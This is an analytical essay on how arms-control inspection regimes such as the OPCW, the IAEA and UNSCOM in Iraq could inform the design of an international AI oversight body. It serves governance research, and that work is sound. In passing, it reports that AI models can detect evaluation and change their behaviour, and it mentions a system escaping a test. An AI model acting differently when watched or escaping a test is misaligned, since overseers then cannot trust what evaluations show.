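No state seems ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people in 2018. Greengarden (2020) considered the option of requesting an inspection in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and called it "uncharted territory". The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) was still about preparing for one.

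There were treaty members to suspect. Syria joined in 2013, yet in May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared munitions there, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors found these weapons only after the government that had hidden them fell, and they searched with the new authorities' support. Even then they depended on their hosts. The OPCW (2026) had to postpone a 2025 visit to another undeclared site until January 2026 because nobody could guarantee its staff's safety.

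A challenge inspection might not have found the weapons any sooner, since the accuser has to name the site. But the risks to the accuser help explain why the procedure has gone unused for so long. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and invites an accusation in return. The voting rule matters less, since Syria's ally Russia would have needed some thirty other votes to block a request.

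Defenders of the right can reply that it may deter cheating without ever being used. The record cannot rule this out, although the right plainly did not deter Syria. The negotiators gave every state the power to act on its suspicions and assumed that some state would want to. Under the test, they should have examined this assumption.

### From chemical to biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union broke it with a large secret programme that defectors revealed. In the 1990s the parties began to draft a protocol that would add verification, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was the obvious model. The draft of April 2001 provided for declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations on request and a permanent organisation. The United States rejected it that July, and by the end of the year the parties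 had given up on the protocol.

The technical explanation for the collapse is that the chemical model depends on tracking quantities, which doesn't work for biological weapons. Someone can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a single vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and then quickly destroy the evidence. Taylor argued that biological inspectors would therefore have needed more intrusive powers than chemical inspectors, but the draft gave them weaker powers and a smaller organisation. He thought that in difficult cases such a system would at best raise questions about a suspect, and at worst let a government receive inspectors while it kept cheating.

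Taylor's own account is partly political, though. Governments had negotiated over chemical weapons for more than twenty years and reached the final deal only in 1991 and 1992, when the collapse of the Soviet Union had disoriented the usual blocs. He doubted that anyone could have negotiated the same treaty a decade later. The United States also had commercial reasons to object. It had the largest biotechnology industry, and Wasil and colleagues attribute its rejection of a proposed verification method to fears for proprietary information.

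Both explanations are needed. European governments were ready to finish the text, so the technical difficulty alone does not explain its failure. A friendlier American administration could have signed it, but inspectors would still have had little chance of finding a hidden laboratory. The technical difficulty probably explains why nobody could offer a text that was both strong and acceptable, since stronger powers would have exposed more company secrets. Politics explains why the parties abandoned a weak text instead of adopting it for its symbolic value.

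The technical objection deserves more weight from a designer because it would have remained after a change of government. It is also the objection that the test would have identified. Declarations and visits had worked for chemical weapons because a chemical arsenal is bulky, but the negotiators applied them to weapons that are not bulky.

### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA has attracted more attention and more criticism than any other model for AI oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and cites ten that discuss the IAEA as a model. The review shows that scholars have examined the idea closely and that most of them stress its limits. It covers only works that use the nuclear comparison, so it does not show how the IAEA compares in popularity with, say, ICAO.

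An analogy with the IAEA easily meets May's minimum:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The same technology has civilian and military uses | Private companies own most of the leading facilities |
| Production on a large scale needs costly plants and a scarce input | Anyone who holds a finished model can copy it |
| A few states are far ahead and others want access | Governments disagree about the danger, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a bomb could do |

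IAEA inspectors rely on the fact that matter does not appear or vanish. If 100 kilograms of uranium enter a plant and 97 come out, the operator has to account for the other three. Chips are conserved in the same way, but AI models are not, because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts the difference and bases his proposed agency on AI chips. He points out that their supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training runs also need a great deal of power, and Belfield thinks a run in 2030 could require 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. An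 agency could therefore concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

His proposal also includes an incentive. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered states peaceful nuclear technology.

Belfield says his argument would fail if performance stopped improving with more compute, or if developers could get the same results through better algorithms or by spreading training over many sites. Harack and colleagues, designing for the worst case, assumed that developers could do both. Alexander's question is useful here. An AI body modelled on the IAEA should decide in advance how much distributed training, or how fast a fall in the compute needed for a given capability, would make it change its methods.

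Even then the chips would cover only part of the job, because someone still has to judge whether a trained model is safe. The nuclear comparison is weakest here. A cylinder of uranium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent AI models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Full access to a model doesn't solve this, so giving inspectors better access, the usual remedy, may not help.

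Maas and Villalobos also collect other kinds of objection. Kaushik and Korda compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission, but their objection does not apply to an agency that regulates only the largest training runs. Howard's fear that central control would favour companies that are already powerful is more serious, because Belfield's agency would be easiest to run if the number of companies stayed small. Others point out that the IAEA gained its strongest inspection powers forty years after it was founded, which would be far too late for a technology that changes within months.

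One critic, Stewart, would copy a different part of the IAEA: its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. These missions work because governments invite them and want the advice, and governments building AI safety institutes may want similar advice. AI missions would not catch a government that was hiding something, but they could start soon.

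Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, draw attention to past errors, or make an ambitious idea respectable enough to discuss. This is true, and a good reason to keep studying nuclear history, but it does not help much with drafting, because a copied clause has to work in its new setting.

### Aviation, finance and satellites

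Maas and Villalobos list the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) among the common examples of bodies that coordinate national rules. Its founders in 1944 agreed easily on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, but not on the economics of flying. The Americans, who led the world in building aircraft, wanted open skies, while the British wanted an authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never resolved this and left routes to deals between pairs of countries. The Regroup Playbook suggests the same division for AI, with common safety standards and separate talks on export controls and access to compute.

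Countries follow ICAO's standards largely because other governments can refuse entry to airlines from a country with poor oversight. The threat is credible because an aircraft has to land on their territory. An AI model can reach users abroad over the internet, but a government can still ban a company from selling in its market. A proposal by Trager and others would use that power. Their organisation would certify countries' AI regulation, and members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed. This design differs from the one the Playbook takes from Chicago because it joins safety to commerce again. So does Belfield's proposal, which would use access to chips as the main reward for compliance. Separating safety from commerce might make agreement easier, but it would give up the best means of enforcement.

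Aviation is a better model for incident reporting. Pilots and airlines report near misses without fearing that the reports will be used against them in court, though regulators still punish gross negligence. This works because everyone in the industry loses when aircraft crash. AI companies share a similar interest in knowing how a rival's system escaped from a test, though they would probably want to keep some details from attackers. But the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, so a close copy would leave out military AI.

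The reviewers divide financial bodies into those that coordinate national policy and those that watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, is in the first group. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, is in the second. Bremmer and Suleyman propose a board similar to the second for AI. It could help spot trouble early, but it would rely on members to share what they know. Finance ministries have regulators at home who can compel banks to report, but most governments have no such power over AI companies abroad.

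FATF is the more instructive case for enforcement. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks everywhere become wary of doing business with those countries. Access to chips could be used in the same way as access to bank finance, since every country that wants advanced AI needs chips and few can make them. But this kind of pressure works best on countries that depend on the system, and less well on those that run it. FATF's evaluators faulted the United States in 2006 and again in 2016 for letting people hide who owned companies, but FATF never listed it. The United States would be just as hard to pressure through the chip supply, and China is working to end its dependence on that supply.

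Intelsat is a less common model, and *International AI Institutions* does not include it among the usual examples. Governments set it up in 1964 to own and run communications satellites together. The United States had most of the technology and at first held about 60 per cent of the shares through Comsat, a private company created by Congress. Other countries accepted this partly because the arrangement was temporary, and the permanent agreement of the 1970s reduced American control. For people who want an international AI laboratory, Intelsat is a more encouraging example than the 1946 plan because it was put into practice and gave a private company a role.

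The United States shared control of Intelsat because it needed partners. An international call by satellite needs a ground station in the receiving country, so each new member made the network more valuable. In AI, the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands and Taiwan bargaining power. But an American company can sell its AI services abroad without giving its customers' governments a share in the business. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War and founded a rival, Intersputnik. That did no harm to Intelsat's customers, whereas a rival AI laboratory outside the agreement would defeat much of the agreement's purpose.

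### The Uppsala hybrid

If no single body passes the test, a designer can take parts from several, as many of the works Hatz reviewed recommend. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) proposes such a combination, drawing on a database of 33 arms control treaties. The proposed organisation would resemble the OPCW in its institutions, especially in how it involves industry. Its technical system would follow that of the CTBTO, which monitors continuously with 337 facilities and treats inspection as a backstop.

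It would have three parts:

- A monitoring network would collect data on power use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing, as well as information that companies sent voluntarily.
- Inspectors would visit sites because of anomalies in these data, at a state's request, or on a routine schedule for the largest facilities.
- Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without an accusation from any state.

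The OPCW was an unusual choice, since Maas and Villalobos had listed it three years earlier among the bodies that writers on AI rarely discussed. Andersson Sundén's group at Uppsala also acknowledges where its comparisons fail. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring a hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which governments could afford if they were willing to pay inspectors more than their own ministers. The group also blames the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of experienced staff. An AI body with fixed terms would have to keep replacing people who are very hard to hire.

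The paper overstates another difference when it contrasts sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The chemical treaty also covers ingredients with ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into both mustard gas and ballpoint ink, so chemical inspectors already have to judge what a plant is for. Declared quantities and customers help them do this, and AI inspectors might use similar clues.

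The CTBTO half of the design does worse on the test. The CTBTO's network works because a nuclear explosion sends waves through rock, and the state that set it off cannot stop them from reaching sensors in other countries. Earthquakes send out waves too, but scientists can usually tell the two apart. A large data centre also leaves traces, above all in its demand for electricity, but a forbidden training run may draw the same power as a permitted one, or as a busy week of serving customers. A network modelled on the CTBTO's would therefore be good at finding large undeclared data centres but much less good at finding breaches inside declared ones.

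Automatic triggers are the most original part of the proposal, and they address the failure of the OPCW's challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron, so they remove the need for a request. Neither parent body has such triggers. The OPCW waits for an accusation, and the test ban treaty, if it ever enters into force, will require 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an on-site inspection. The designers arrived at the triggers by asking why challenge inspections had failed, which is closer to Wiens's method than to copying.

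False alarms could still ruin the network. Suppose it watches 1,000 data centres and each has a 1 per cent chance a month of an innocent anomaly that triggers an inspection. That would lead to about 120 inspections a year. If the network also caught one real breach that year, only one inspection in 121 would find anything. Governments would soon lose patience, and companies would object to so many fruitless inspections. A stricter trigger would reduce the false alarms but miss more breaches, and states would bargain over where to set it with their own data centres in mind.

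It would take less effort to ask the operator for an explanation first, as the IAEA does when a state's accounts don't add up. The treaty could set a deadline of a few days and require an automatic inspection if the operator didn't answer or the data contradicted its answer. No state would have to accuse another, which is the benefit of the Uppsala idea, and inspectors would spend their time on the cases nobody could explain.

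## How the inspections in Iraq worked and what they depended on

The people who planned the inspections in Iraq in 1991 had almost nothing to copy. The nearest precedent was the Allied commission that tried to disarm Germany after the First World War, but Germany hid weapons from it and had begun to rearm in secret before it left in 1927. The inspectors in Iraq did much better. When they left in December 1998, Iraq had almost no banned weapons, though hardly anyone believed this until American forces occupied and searched the country in 2003.

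### Two inspectorates and three resolutions

On 3 April 1991, five weeks after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council created UNSCOM to deal with everything except the nuclear programme, which it assigned to the director general of the IAEA.

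The Security Council deliberately assigned the nuclear inspections to the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency personally, rather than to the agency. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, explains in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that the agency's governing bodies could not have run such a coercive operation. The inspectors were also likely to find weapon designs that could help other countries build a bomb. The director general therefore formed an Iraq Action Team outside the agency's safeguards department, whose inspectors had visited Iraq for years without detecting the secret programme. The Action Team could visit an undeclared site only after UNSCOM had designated it.

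Three resolutions defined the inspectors' task:

- Resolution 687 (April 1991) required Iraq to declare its weapons within 15 days and to accept their destruction under supervision.
- Resolution 707 (August 1991), which followed Iraq's first attempts to hide equipment, demanded "full, final and complete" disclosure, immediate access to any site, and freedom for the inspectors to fly over the whole country.
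- Resolution 715 (October 1991) approved plans for long-term monitoring, so that Iraq could not rebuild what it had lost.

The inspectors' detailed powers came from an exchange of letters, which Iraq first rejected and then accepted on 14 May 1991 under an implicit threat of renewed war. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take away documents, question people, collect samples and install cameras. Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, calls this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. He thought the Council had made one clear mistake in dividing the work between UNSCOM and the IAEA, which led to turf battles, and he would have put UNSCOM in charge of everything.

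### The work, step by step

Iraq's first declarations were incomplete and misleading. UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments, and some of them supplied intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out. When inspectors proved that Iraq had omitted something, it usually admitted that item, announced that it had now disclosed everything, and went on hiding the rest. The false declarations were still useful because inspectors could compare them with outside evidence and follow up the discrepancies.

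The 15-day deadline did some harm. *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001) argues that Iraq missed it without consequences, and that nobody could easily set a serious deadline after that. Hatt, who was a British defence official and one of the commissioners who advised UNSCOM, thinks two or three months would have been realistic.

For each inspection, governments lent experts for two weeks or more, often from their own weapons laboratories. Teams of three to more than 50 people met in Bahrain for a briefing and flew to Iraq together. For a surprise visit, they took a roundabout route to keep their Iraqi escorts from guessing the destination, told the workers on site to stay where they were, and used helicopters to watch for anyone removing equipment. Distant sites were harder to surprise because Iraq demanded 15 hours' notice of any helicopter flight, supposedly so that its air defences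 could stand down. The teams responded by naming a large block of airspace instead of their destination.

Inspectors often learned more from documents than from the sites themselves. In September 1991 Iraqi soldiers held an IAEA team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to give up papers on the design of a nuclear weapon. The team kept the papers. Interviews took more patience, since Iraqi officials filmed every conversation and few employees dared to speak freely. Inspectors questioned the same senior people repeatedly over several years, looking for contradictions.

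The teams used satellite and aerial images to decide where to go. In June 1991 an IAEA team glimpsed large objects on lorries, but Iraqi soldiers kept the inspectors out of the barracks where the lorries had stopped, and the lorries had gone by the time they got in. American satellites tracked the lorries to another base. The inspectors arrived as the lorries were leaving and chased them, and soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The lorries were carrying calutrons, giant electromagnets that enrich uranium by a 1940s method that most Western analysts had not thought to look for. Later that year the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM chose what the plane photographed and kept the film, which it could not do with satellite images.

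Destruction was slow and dangerous. About 100 experts from 23 countries took two years to destroy the declared chemical stockpile, according to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. By March 1998, UNSCOM (1998) had supervised the destruction of:

- 48 long-range missiles
- 38,537 chemical munitions, some filled and some empty
- 690 tonnes of chemical agent
- more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making it

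Hatt notes that this was more than the coalition's bombers had destroyed in the war.

Long-term monitoring covered factories and laboratories that could make either civilian goods or weapons, and it became fully operational in late 1994. Ekéus described it in *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, an interview with Arms Control Today as he was leaving in 1997. More than 100 people worked at the Baghdad centre, including about 20 specialists who made unannounced visits every day. Some 150 cameras monitored important machines. From 1996, every government also had to report sales to Iraq of listed equipment with possible military uses. Ekéus expected all this to continue for many years after the last weapon had gone, because Iraq's scientists would still know how to make more.

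### How inspectors found the biological programme

In 1991 Iraq declared no biological weapons. That August, the first biological inspection team went to a laboratory at Salman Pak, south of Baghdad, and found that the Iraqis had demolished several buildings two weeks earlier, burned the records and spread fresh earth over the site. Iraq admitted only to some defensive research by ten scientists. UNSCOM noticed that the list of names included senior officials and technicians but hardly any middle managers, and suspected that Iraq was hiding people.

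Inspectors also visited Al Hakam, a factory in the desert that supposedly made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Many of them concluded that it could not have made weapons, because it had none of the safety equipment that a Western germ laboratory would need. But its drying machine produced particles so fine that they would hang in the air and reach deep into the lungs instead of settling on crops.

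The strongest evidence came from Iraq's suppliers. UNSCOM learned from them that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to four regional clinics for medical tests, and that rioters had burned down all four. Yet Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing amount would have lasted them about 85 years. Iraq had also bought the medium in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals buy it in packets of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened.

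UNSCOM reported these findings to the Council in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over crates of documents and equipment from a chicken farm, blamed Kamel for hiding them, and admitted that it had put the agents into weapons. More than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme, and Al Hakam had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin. UNSCOM blew up the factory in June 1996.

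People often credit Kamel with this discovery. Rosenberg (2004) recounts in *Enforcing WMD Treaties* that Ekéus disagreed, replying that the inspectors had already exposed the programme and learned few new details from Kamel. The report to the Council and Iraq's first admission both came before the defection, which supports Ekéus on the programme's existence. But Iraq admitted only after the defection that it had filled weapons, and Tucker calls the crates an intelligence windfall. Access alone had settled very little. Inspectors had walked around Al Hakam and disagreed about what they saw.

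### What the inspectors depended on

Iraq would never have accepted these terms without its defeat. But the coalition had not occupied the country, so Saddam Hussein kept an army and intelligence services that could obstruct the inspectors, and the Council had to keep renewing its threats. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team out of the Agriculture Ministry for 17 days and gave way only when the Council threatened military action. SIPRI's *Iraq*, a fact sheet from the final crisis, reports that Iraq backed down whenever other countries seemed ready to use force, but that each crisis left them less willing to use it again.

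Sanctions were meant to give Iraq a positive reason to cooperate. The Council had banned most trade with Iraq in 1990, and Resolution 687 promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. Hatt thinks this was a good offer on paper but failed because Iraq gained nothing by complying in part. He would have lifted sanctions in stages, in return for specific actions.

The offer to end sanctions in return for disarmament then became a much weaker incentive. From December 1996 Iraq could sell oil to buy food and medicine, which relieved some of the pressure. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had complied on weapons. Iraqi officials who believed her had little reason to hand over anything more.

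Only the Council could carry out the threats or lift the sanctions, so both depended on its members agreeing. By 1995 France and Russia were pressing to lift sanctions, and UNSCOM's evidence on biological weapons helped persuade the Council to keep them. In June 1997 its members still voted unanimously to demand full cooperation. Ekéus took this as proof that they would put the Council's credibility above their own interests, though he conceded that the vote had taken strong American leadership. But that October, France, Russia, China and two other members abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban, and within a week Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. Hatt says that UNSCOM became less and less effective once these splits were in the open, and eventually could not function coherently.

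Unrestricted access had lost much of its value before then. Inspectors learned a great deal about the nuclear and missile programmes from surprise visits in the first two years, but after 1992 these visits mostly turned up nothing. Iraqi agents had bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and joined their local staff. Tucker cites a German magazine report that Kamel, meeting Ekéus in Jordan in 1995, recognised the interpreter as one of his own spies.

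Iraq began to restrict access more openly in 1996. That March it kept a team outside a ministry building for 18 hours, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman admitted that any incriminating papers had probably gone by the time the team got in. In June it declared five military bases off limits. Ekéus got his inspectors in by agreeing to special procedures for sensitive sites. The United States and some of its allies complained that this was a concession, according to a 2000 account from the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq could argue for limits on access because Resolution 687 also affirmed its sovereignty. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and agreed to further special rules for inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces.

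### Borrowed experts and borrowed intelligence

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* records that UNSCOM, using staff borrowed from governments, had its first team in Iraq within two months. Hiring would have taken much longer, because very few people had made chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and they came from a handful of countries. But governments that sent their best experts in the early years later tended to send less experienced ones, and newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that earlier teams already knew.

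UNSCOM also depended on governments for money. It received nothing from the regular UN budget and relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets until the end of 1996, when it began to receive 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil sales. Ekéus complained that he had spent far too much time raising funds.

National intelligence agencies were reluctant at first to share their secrets with the UN. UNSCOM persuaded them by setting up a unit that could protect and analyse sensitive material, and Ekéus said that the agencies went from sharing a little information to sharing a lot. By 1997 he believed that UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's weapons than any single government.

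This closeness became a serious problem in late 1996, when UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq hid things as well as what it hid. Ekéus explained that Iraq trusted only its most elite organisations with the concealment, so his inspectors followed those organisations. Some of them also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about who moved the documents could help an inspector find a missile part or help a foreign government plan an attack on the regime.

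Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military, apparently without UNSCOM's knowledge. Hatt, whose ministry had supplied staff, insists that UNSCOM handled intelligence with care. In UNMOVIC's lessons, inspectors describe a strong perception that the United States had compromised UNSCOM. Both could be true, because UNSCOM could protect the secrets that governments gave it but had little control over what borrowed experts did for the governments that paid them.

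By the time of these reports UNSCOM had left Iraq. Iraq stopped new inspections in August 1998 and ended its cooperation with monitoring in October. It relented in November, when American and British air strikes were imminent. On 15 December Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff the next day, and within hours the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The inspectors left because of the coming air strikes, although people often say that Iraq expelled them. Iraq then refused to let them back.

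### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Most of the changes were meant to make the new body independent of governments and more professional.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid them | The UN hired them on fixed-term contracts |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors; the rest learned on the job | Several weeks for every inspector |
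| Satellite images | Almost all came from governments | UNMOVIC bought commercial images |
| Analysis | The same people inspected and analysed | Separate divisions |

UN contracts forbade inspectors to take instructions from any government, and UNMOVIC's policy was to accept intelligence from governments but give them none in return. The Security Council improved the terms for Iraq by offering to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation, but it also took a larger part in running UNMOVIC. The Washington Institute warned that UNMOVIC would therefore succeed only if the Council supported it. France, Russia and China had all abstained in the vote that created UNMOVIC.

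Not all the changes worked as planned. UNMOVIC meant to rotate its staff between inspection and analysis, but once inspections began, the two divisions competed for the few experienced people. UNMOVIC had kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

The new rules dealt with many of Iraq's stated objections, yet Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It let the inspectors in only in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely, so even a more independent inspectorate needed the threat of force to gain access.

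UNMOVIC then worked very fast, making 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion began. UN inspectors had never visited 88 of those sites before. Rosenberg estimates that UNMOVIC had about 120 inspectors and 65 support staff at its peak, and a budget for that year of roughly $80 million, a quarter of which went on hiring aircraft. It found and destroyed missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit, but found no significant chemical or biological weapons.

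### Why nobody could see that it had worked

After the invasion, the United States sent in the Iraq Survey Group, with 1,400 specialists. The group spent $300 million in its first three months and found no stocks of banned weapons. Ekéus says it concluded that UNSCOM and the Action Team had completed their task by 1997. He was reporting a verdict on his own work, but other evidence supports it. In January 2004 the Washington Post reported on a letter that the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate wrote to one of Saddam Hussein's sons just after Kamel's defection. The letter listed everything Iraq was still hiding from the inspectors, and according to Rosenberg, UNSCOM had found and destroyed every item by 1998.

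Ekéus himself did not know this when he left in 1997. He believed that Iraq was still trying to keep biological agents, the nerve agent VX and parts for longer-range missiles.

The uncertainty arose mainly because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in the summer of 1991. It had declared 48 operational missiles and secretly kept another 85, according to figures from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It also kept all its biological weapons. As the inspections began, it destroyed most of what it had kept, along with many of the records. Iraq had therefore destroyed more missiles by itself than under UNSCOM's supervision, but it could not prove it.

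In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept and then destroyed missiles and chemical weapons, but it still denied having had a biological weapons programme. Inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened from the debris. UNSCOM's accounts, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, list 29,662 chemical and biological munitions that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. UNSCOM accepted that about 13,660 of these were gone, although the explosions had left too little to count. Iraq said it had melted down another 15,900 empty munitions, which nobody could confirm. About 100 more, which Iraq said it had filled with biological agents, were also unaccounted for.

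A gap like this could mean that the weapons were hidden or that they no longer existed. Further searches did little to settle the question, because Iraq spied on the inspectors, which made their failure to find anything almost worthless as evidence of its innocence. If an inspector thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Iraq was hiding weapons, and a search had a 60 per cent chance of finding any that were hidden, finding nothing would lower the probability that they existed to about 29 per cent. If spies usually warned Iraq, so that the chance of a find was only 10 per cent, finding nothing would lower it only to about 47 per cent.

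The quantities that mattered were also very small. UNSCOM's experts judged that a handful of missiles filled with VX or dried anthrax would still threaten Iraq's neighbours. No inspectorate could have ruled out the existence of so few weapons in a country with many thousands of buildings, most of which nobody had searched. UNMOVIC's inspectors later called proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in, avoided most of this difficulty.

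Before the invasion, UNMOVIC sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups. Many governments read such lists as inventories of hidden weapons, although UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, had warned the Council in February 2003 not to assume that missing items still existed. American intelligence agencies were poorly placed to correct the mistake because they had relied on the inspectors more than they realised, and after 1998 they were largely extrapolating from old information.

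Rosenberg puts part of the blame on the inspectors' secrecy. She thinks UNSCOM and UNMOVIC could have settled some questions by publishing more of their technical data. That might have helped outsiders see how small some of the gaps were. But no publication could have shown what had become of 15,900 empty bombs and shells if Iraq really had melted them down with nobody watching.

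## How inspections worked where states had agreed to them

South Africa also destroyed its weapons with nobody watching, but the IAEA was satisfied that they were gone within six months of the country admitting it had built them. Many of the same inspectors worked in both countries, but South Africa's government wanted them to succeed and had much better records. Libya, Syria and the two Cold War superpowers also agreed to inspections, for very different reasons and with mixed results.

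### South Africa

Between 1979 and 1989 South Africa built six simple nuclear devices, five of them usable as weapons, and made the uranium core of a seventh. The government then took them apart, melted down the cores and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. That October it declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium to the IAEA but did not mention the bombs, and the treaty did not require it to. Inspectors could guess where the uranium had come from. Demetrius Perricos, who led them, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded by the American government laboratory PNNL, that nobody would make so much to fuel one research reactor.

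The inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the enriched uranium it had produced. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, which contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. It produces a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of waste that contains a lower percentage of uranium-235 than natural uranium. Together, the product and waste should contain all the uranium-235 that went in, so a shortfall could mean hidden product. In 1992 the inspectors reported that the figures did not balance.

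The problem was the waste, according to Cochran's *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994). The plant's operators had measured the valuable product precisely but had never accurately weighed or analysed the waste, which sat in about 600 cylinders. It totalled some 370,600 kilograms and contained on average 0.456 per cent uranium-235, give or take 0.071 percentage points. That margin of error equals about 263 kilograms of uranium-235, or 526 kilograms at the two standard deviations that statisticians usually allow. On Cochran's figures, a simple bomb takes roughly 55 kilograms, so the larger margin was enough for nine bombs. The actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that margin but could still have meant one bomb or nearly two, so the material balance alone could not establish whether South Africa had kept any uranium back.

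The inspectors therefore worked out how much the plant could have produced. Its operators had kept 15 years of operating records, against their own rules. The inspectors used these records and hand calculators to reconstruct the plant's whole history, including the months when it had stood idle. To rule out forgery, they gave sample pages to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, all of which confirmed the dates. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's capacity matched the declaration.

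On 24 March 1993, one day after officials finished destroying most of the weapon documents, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear bombs. He expected elections and the end of apartheid, and his government wanted to leave a clear record, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020). Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee cleared to examine the bomb designs. The African National Congress, which would win the elections, had also been pressing for full disclosure, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The head of the state nuclear corporation later said the government had kept quiet until then partly because it feared inspections like those in Iraq.

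South Africa invited the inspectors to go wherever they liked, with two exceptions agreed beforehand. They could not ask who abroad had supplied the programme, because people still in the country might face prosecution for breaking sanctions. They also could not examine the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs.

Officials had kept some parts from each bomb, so the inspectors could compare the numbers on them with logbooks of how each bomb was built. They also audited every transfer of bomb-grade uranium between the weapons factory and the nuclear corporation, and found that all of it had come back. Inspectors watched as two shafts in the Kalahari desert, drilled for a nuclear test, were filled with sand and concrete.

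In South Africa, nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, or how the first bomb, built for a demonstration, was taken apart. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and that analysing some of the waste took another two years.

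Nobody can now repeat the check on the weapons. The inspectors burned the remaining weapon papers in the desert so that no one could use them to build a bomb. The IAEA then lost most of its own notes and photographs. Some turned up in 2008, but a filing clerk destroyed them the next year.

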